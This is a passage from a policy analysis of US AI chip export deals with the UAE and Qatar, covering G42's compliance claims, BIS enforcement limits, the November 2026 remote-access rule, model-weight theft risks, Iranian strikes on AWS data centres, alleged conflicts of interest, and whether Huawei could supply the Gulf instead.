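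G42 says its own compliance system fills this gap. In a November 2025 press release carried by Medianet (2025), the company promised that the chips would run inside a "Regulated Technology Environment" approved under Commerce Department guidelines. On its website, G42 says the system's controls include restricted physical and network access, personnel screening and continuous monitoring, in line with US government cybersecurity standards.

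Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* traces G42's work on secure systems partly to the Cloud Act, a 2018 US law that lets American investigators demand data US companies hold abroad. The UAE saw such laws as a threat to its control of its own data. The same tools can keep out both Chinese users and American investigators, so it matters who can read the logs. G42's February 2026 proposal for continuous verification would help if US officials could see the results directly.

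Another reply to the critics is that US companies will operate most of the capacity, including two thirds of the chips planned for Qatar. An American operator has more to fear from US prosecutors than a foreign one and is less likely to help smugglers, but it may still want Chinese customers. Downing reported that Nvidia tightened its limits on overseas rentals in November 2026 by requiring its cloud partners to have at least 51% non-Chinese business, which would apparently still allow a Chinese share of up to 49%.

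### Whether BIS can enforce the conditions

BIS has a small budget for the amount of trade it oversees. Congress gave it about $191 million for the 2025 fiscal year and about $235 million for 2026 to control exports of everything from machine tools to AI chips. It has only about a dozen export control officers abroad. Unlike most countries, the UAE has one of their posts, but that office also has to watch for goods passing through one of the world's busiest trading hubs on their way to Iran and Russia.

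BIS expects the July rule to reduce licence applications by about 50 a year across all types of goods, saving applicants only 25 hours and $950. Each application also let officials ask who would receive an item and why. For approved entities, BIS now has to find problems through inspections and intelligence instead.

C4ADS argues for meaningful checks on end users after a sale and closer coordination between BIS and its foreign partners. It found the smuggling in public trade data and purchasing records, which suggests why these measures matter. BIS has enough staff to count racks at a few large Gulf sites, but checking who owns hundreds of cloud customers is a much bigger job, and BIS has left most of it to the data centre operators.

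### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could generally rent advanced chips in a foreign data centre without breaking US export controls. BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). However, sellers had needed a licence to supply the chips themselves to Chinese-headquartered companies abroad since 2023, as BIS reminded them in May 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) called cloud access "a path of least resistance" around the controls.

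The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed that path with an interim final rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026 while the public comment period was still open. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies that are based, or have their ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. According to BIS's press release, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, so the push for it seems to have come from outside the bureau.

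The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS calculates a chip's score by multiplying its peak operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its score is 15,832 and it takes 758 H100s to exceed the threshold. TechPowerUp's *U.S. Cracks Down on China Renting AI GPUs Through Overseas Data Centers* puts the equivalent at roughly 330 B200s. For GB300s the number is about 200, or fewer than three full racks.

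This is too little to train a leading model in 2026, but still useful. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with similar computing speed. A company using 757 H100s could repeat that run in about five months without crossing the threshold.

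### A Chinese customer in Abu Dhabi

Suppose Core42, G42's cloud subsidiary, rents H100s in Abu Dhabi to a software company registered in Dubai whose ultimate parent is in Shanghai. The Dubai address makes no difference, because the rule follows the parent. G42's status as an approved entity doesn't help either. The July rule left the controls in part 744 of the export regulations in force for approved entities, and the new control is in that part. Whether Core42 needs a licence then depends on the amount of computing power and what the customer does with it:

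| What the customer rents | Processing performance | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| 700 H100s to train a language model | 11.1 million | No |
| 800 H100s to train a language model | 12.7 million | Yes |
| 400 H100s at each of two linked data centres | 12.7 million | Yes, because linked sites count together |
| 800 H100s through a reseller | 12.7 million | Yes, because indirect access counts |
| 800 H100s to recommend products in a shopping app | 12.7 million | No, because commercial recommender systems are exempt |

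It is less clear whether an operator must add together the computing power rented by two unrelated Chinese customers with 400 H100s each. BIS's explanation of the rule refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in another to computing power for "companies". A cautious operator would add them together.

If the seller knows about the Chinese customer before shipping the chips, the seller needs the licence. If the customer arrives later and crosses the threshold, the data centre's owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, needs it instead. If Core42 was already serving such a customer before 19 November 2026, it would have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or stop serving the customer. BIS reviews applications case by case, so it could allow the arrangement.

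The same steps apply in Qatar and when Oracle or Microsoft runs the data centre. In Qatar, Commerce could use its individual licences to bar Chinese customers below the threshold as well.

The rule's weakness is that operators may not know who owns their customers. They have to investigate whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer, but a shell company with a hidden Chinese owner may pass those checks. Ownership can be hard to trace, as C4ADS found when it tried to establish who ultimately owns Megaspeed. BIS has some leverage over operators that ignore signs of evasion. It has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a downgrade in their export control status. G42's approval also expires on 6 April 2027, seven weeks after the deadline for existing customers, which gives BIS an opportunity to examine G42's customer list.

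### Theft of AI models

An American AI company that serves customers from data centres in Abu Dhabi will usually have to store its model's weights there. Anyone who copied the weights would have the model without paying to train it or moving any chips. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

The November rule does not address this danger. According to Morrison Foerster, it deleted the export classification for model weights that the Biden administration had created in the AI diffusion rule. BIS had never enforced those controls, so little changed in practice. A licence requirement would not have stopped a thief, but it could have given BIS a say in which models companies place in the Gulf and how well they protect them. Companies now mostly decide this themselves, subject to whatever the unpublished security conditions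 require.

The limits on computing power would do little to stop a thief from using a stolen model. Sixteen H100s have enough memory to hold a terabyte of weights and run the model for a modest number of users. A Chinese company may rent about fifty times that much computing power abroad without a licence.

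## Whether the most powerful AI data centres should be placed in the Gulf

Critics would have other reasons to oppose the Gulf deals even if no chip or computing time ever reached China. The chips could have gone to American data centres, authoritarian governments will have power over the sites, Iran can hit them, and Washington may have received little in return. Supporters reply that the Gulf states would buy from China if the US refused to sell.

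### Chips that could have gone to American data centres

If Nvidia can't make enough chips to meet demand, every chip it sells to the Gulf is one fewer for a data centre in the US. Enough such sales would put some of the world's largest AI sites abroad and erode the American lead in computing capacity. The US has 54% of the world's capacity, according to an estimate cited in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025).

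Defenders of the deals answer that electricity is scarcer than chips in the US. They argue that a chip is useless without a powered building to house it, so sending it to Abu Dhabi deprives American users of little. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported this view in late 2025 when he said that the company had chips in storage because it lacked powered buildings for them. That same autumn, however, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that cloud AI chips were sold out. Both may have been right, since some companies can be short of power while others are short of chips. There doesn't seem to be a public estimate of how many Gulf-bound chips would otherwise have sat idle.

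Construction times offer some indirect evidence on whether electricity is the main obstacle to building data centres in the US. In Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), scholars at the Carnegie Endowment estimate that connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months in the UAE before the war and about two years in the US. That two-month difference is small if electricity is the main obstacle, although the gap could be wider for gigawatt sites. The UAE's power supply is also limited. According to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), the full Abu Dhabi campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand.

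The UAE has also promised to match its data centres with investment in American ones, and BIS wrote in the July 2026 rule that the UAE's access to chips would not compromise the US buildout. This reply is in tension with the one about electricity. If power is the limit, data centres built with Emirati money will face the same wait for grid connections as any others, and if chips are the limit, they will need those too. The investment would help most if money were short, but the largest American companies don't seem short of it. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon alone has committed $220 billion of capital spending in 2026. Reuters puts the cost of Stargate UAE's whole first gigawatt at $30 billion.

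That comparison also suggests that displacement has been small so far. It would become serious if the UAE built all 5 gigawatts while American companies were still short of chips. Even then, American companies would use much of the capacity, so the strength of the objection depends partly on how much it matters that the chips are under another government's jurisdiction.

### What a host government could do

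The UAE or Qatar could inspect, tax or seize a data centre on its soil, or cut off its electricity. International law recognises this authority under the territorial principle, which lets a state regulate what happens within its borders. Under the nationality principle, a state can also regulate its own citizens and companies abroad, so the US could order Microsoft or Oracle to keep records on customers in Abu Dhabi, or to stop serving one of them.

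Richardson and colleagues tried to measure the extent of that second kind of authority. They catalogued 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the US and recorded the operator where public sources named one. American companies ran 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of the total investment, which the researchers used as a proxy for computing power. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share of investment was 56%, and the Chinese share rounded to zero. The data end in the third quarter of 2024, before the Gulf deals. The researchers also could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects, which made up 36% of the investment.

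American legal reach is therefore wide, but a legal claim is weaker than physical control. If Washington ordered an American operator to shut down a site and the UAE ordered the staff to keep it running, the UAE would be better placed to enforce its order because the staff would be on its territory.

The Gulf states also depend on the US for new chips, spare parts and software updates. A government that seized a data centre could expect to lose all three, and the chips would fall behind within a few years. This is a strong deterrent in normal times, but it works slowly in a crisis, when a host can cut the power within hours. Nvidia has said that its chips have no remote kill switch, so the US could not simply turn off a seized site.

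The UAE seems unlikely to seize the data centres outright while it has so much invested in American technology. Quieter influence is more plausible. The Carnegie scholars expect the July rule to give the UAE more say over American AI policy, and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX has already invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

American authority is weakest where G42 runs the chips itself. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Emirati officials have indicated G42 plans to become a US company owned mainly by American investors. That would bring G42 under the nationality principle and give Washington more oversight. But the buildings and their power supply would still be in the UAE, and it matters whether Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser who controls G42, would keep any special rights.

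Some critics worry more about what the Emirati government would do with the computing power. In the 2010s the UAE employed former American intelligence operatives in a hacking programme, Project Raven, whose targets included activists and journalists. Under the July rule, government agencies and the armed forces can buy advanced chips directly, with no American operator in between. Two people told Reuters that officials are also considering putting the data centres that hold military data inside mountains.

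The best answer to concerns about surveillance is that it doesn't require a gigawatt of the newest chips. The UAE could spy on its critics before these deals and could still do so without them. But more computing power would make it easier to search recordings and messages in bulk, so refusing the chips would hinder surveillance somewhat. Military use is different because the US wants it. BIS wrote that the wider package of exports would "better equip the UAE defense establishment to support U.S. interests". Whether that counts against the deal depends on how far one trusts the UAE as an ally.

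### War damage in 2026

On 1 March 2026, drones hit two data centres in the UAE belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military.

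The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from firefighting caused more damage. The strikes disrupted about 60 AWS services, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. Cloud companies divide a region into "availability zones", groups of data centres with separate power and cooling, so that a fire or flood in one leaves the others running. AWS had three zones in the UAE, and the attack knocked out two at once. Separate zones protect well against accidents, but much less well against an enemy who can attack several at once.

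After a ceasefire collapsed in July, Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain again, according to Just Security. On 15 September, six months after the first strikes, AWS announced it could not restore data stored only in one of its UAE zones. Its Bahrain region was also effectively offline. By then, most customers had re-established their operations elsewhere from backups or from copies that were still accessible. AWS said it was replacing the damaged infrastructure but gave no date for restoring service.

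No public report describes a strike on Stargate UAE. In April, Iran threatened the campus in a video with a map of the site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people confirmed to Reuters that the campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked during the war.

The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026) reported that state-backed companies kept building there after taking steps to protect their workers at the height of the fighting. Besides dispersing the later phases, the government is considering putting some facilities underground and adding missile interceptors, jamming equipment and backup cooling. Reuters could not establish how much these measures would cost or how long they would delay the project. Chips spread across many smaller sites could still answer users' requests well, but training one very large model is easier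 when the chips are close together.

The Carnegie scholars tried to estimate the war's financial effect on data centres in the UAE. They assumed a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs excluding computing equipment, and insurance costing 0.5% of capital spending a year, or $150 million a year for a $30 billion project. On those assumptions, which they consider relatively conservative, a UAE data centre would probably earn less than an American one.

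Supporters of building in the Gulf can fairly reply that the AWS sites were ordinary commercial buildings and that customers with backups recovered. Better protection would reduce the damage from another attack, but paying for defences such as missile interceptors, which a data centre in Ohio doesn't need, would use up some of the Gulf's cost advantage. The risk of attack has more direct evidence behind it than any other objection.

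### What Washington received

The July easing put the UAE in the same favoured category as longstanding NATO allies, and the Carnegie scholars could not see what the US got in return. They found no new Emirati security commitments to the US and no visible concession on relations with China or Russia. They also expect Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states to ask for the same treatment.

The administration bases its answer on the military help, investment and export controls that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited in the rule. The BIS press release *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) adds that the UAE has "reaffirmed" its promise of matching investment. According to the Wall Street Journal report, Emirati officials had approached the White House directly after the war began and pointed to India, which gained trade benefits after becoming a major defence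 partner in 2016.

The UAE did give something in return, but most of it came before the rule. It had already helped in the war, and it had promised the investment in 2025. Rewarding an ally for past help can be sensible policy, but in doing so Washington gave up much of its leverage over the UAE's future conduct, apart from G42's deadline to become an American company.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, explains the rule differently. She called it "corrupt" because of Emirati money that went to World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of President Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC report, describes the main transaction, in which MGX bought a $2 billion stake in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and paid in USD1, World Liberty's stablecoin.

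A stablecoin is a digital token meant to stay worth one dollar. The company that issues it typically invests the dollars buyers pay and keeps the interest until someone redeems the tokens. At 4% interest, $2 billion would earn about $80 million a year. MGX's payment therefore gave World Liberty, a new company, a large source of income, though not the $2 billion itself.

The claims about this money rest on very different evidence:

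| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| MGX used USD1 for its $2 billion Binance investment | Documented transaction |
| A company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49% of World Liberty for $500 million | Press reports |
| Trump made $263 million in connection with that purchase | Warren's statement, citing the president's financial disclosure |
| The money influenced decisions on chips | Inference from the timing and the people involved; the White House denies any conflict of interest |

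The timing fits Warren's suspicion, because the reported stake purchase came before the November 2025 approvals. IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026) describes renewed scrutiny of that sequence a year later. But the sequence alone can't show motive, and CNBC noted that nothing in the rule shows that the World Liberty dealings affected it. Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN got the same ceiling as G42 in November 2025, which suggests that the UAE did not receive special treatment at that stage. This comparison is imperfect, though, because the Trump family also has business interests elsewhere in the Gulf.

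The rule's promise to "favorably review" applications involving MGX is its hardest part to explain on defence grounds. The UAE's help against Iran is a reason to favour the country, but it doesn't explain why BIS singled out one investment fund. An innocent explanation is that MGX is a major investor in AI infrastructure, including Stargate in the US, but BIS did not give this or any other reason. Warren has called for Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, to testify, which would give them an opportunity to explain the choice.

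### Whether China could supply the Gulf instead

Supporters of the deals argue that refusing them would hand the region to China. American Security Project's *The United States' Precarious AI Strategy in the Middle East* makes a version of this case, arguing that broad US export controls ceded influence over Gulf AI to Beijing and encouraged China to develop its own chips. Chinese systems inside Gulf cities and security services could then let China spy there. The think tank still wants clearer security requirements and more money for enforcement.

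For large data centres, the argument depends on whether Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, could fill the orders. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all would go to Chinese customers. Its best chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, had roughly a third of the computing power of a GB300. Huawei's 2025 output would therefore have matched the computing power of at most about 67,000 GB300s, slightly less than the 70,000 that Washington approved for G42 and HUMAIN in one announcement.

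Huawei reportedly planned to make about 600,000 910C chips in 2026. Even if it exported all of them, they would equal only some 200,000 GB300s, less than half of the 500,000 chips a year in the reported draft of the UAE framework. Chinese companies would also compete for those chips, and they are willing to pay black-market prices for Nvidia hardware, which suggests that domestic supply falls well short of demand. When Huawei looked for Gulf buyers in 2025, it reportedly offered only a few thousand older chips.

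The Emirati analyst Obaid AlZaabi described the choice similarly in i24NEWS's *UAE bets on US AI as Gulf emerges as battleground* (2026). He said that the UAE chose the Americans because they "hold all the chips" and had made clear that it must work with them exclusively. If that is right, the US was in a strong position to demand conditions.

China can still compete where it doesn't need to export many advanced chips, such as in telecoms equipment, city surveillance systems and AI software. Gulf investors are also investing in other alternatives, and MGX has put more money into a data centre near Paris built around the French AI company Mistral. Refusing all chip sales would probably have pushed the Gulf states further towards such alternatives, and Huawei's output may grow enough to make a larger switch possible.

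This supports selling the Gulf states a substantial number of chips, but gives much less support to the July rule, which lifted the licence requirement and the ceiling for G42. The company had already agreed to remove its Huawei equipment in 2024, when it still needed a licence for every purchase.
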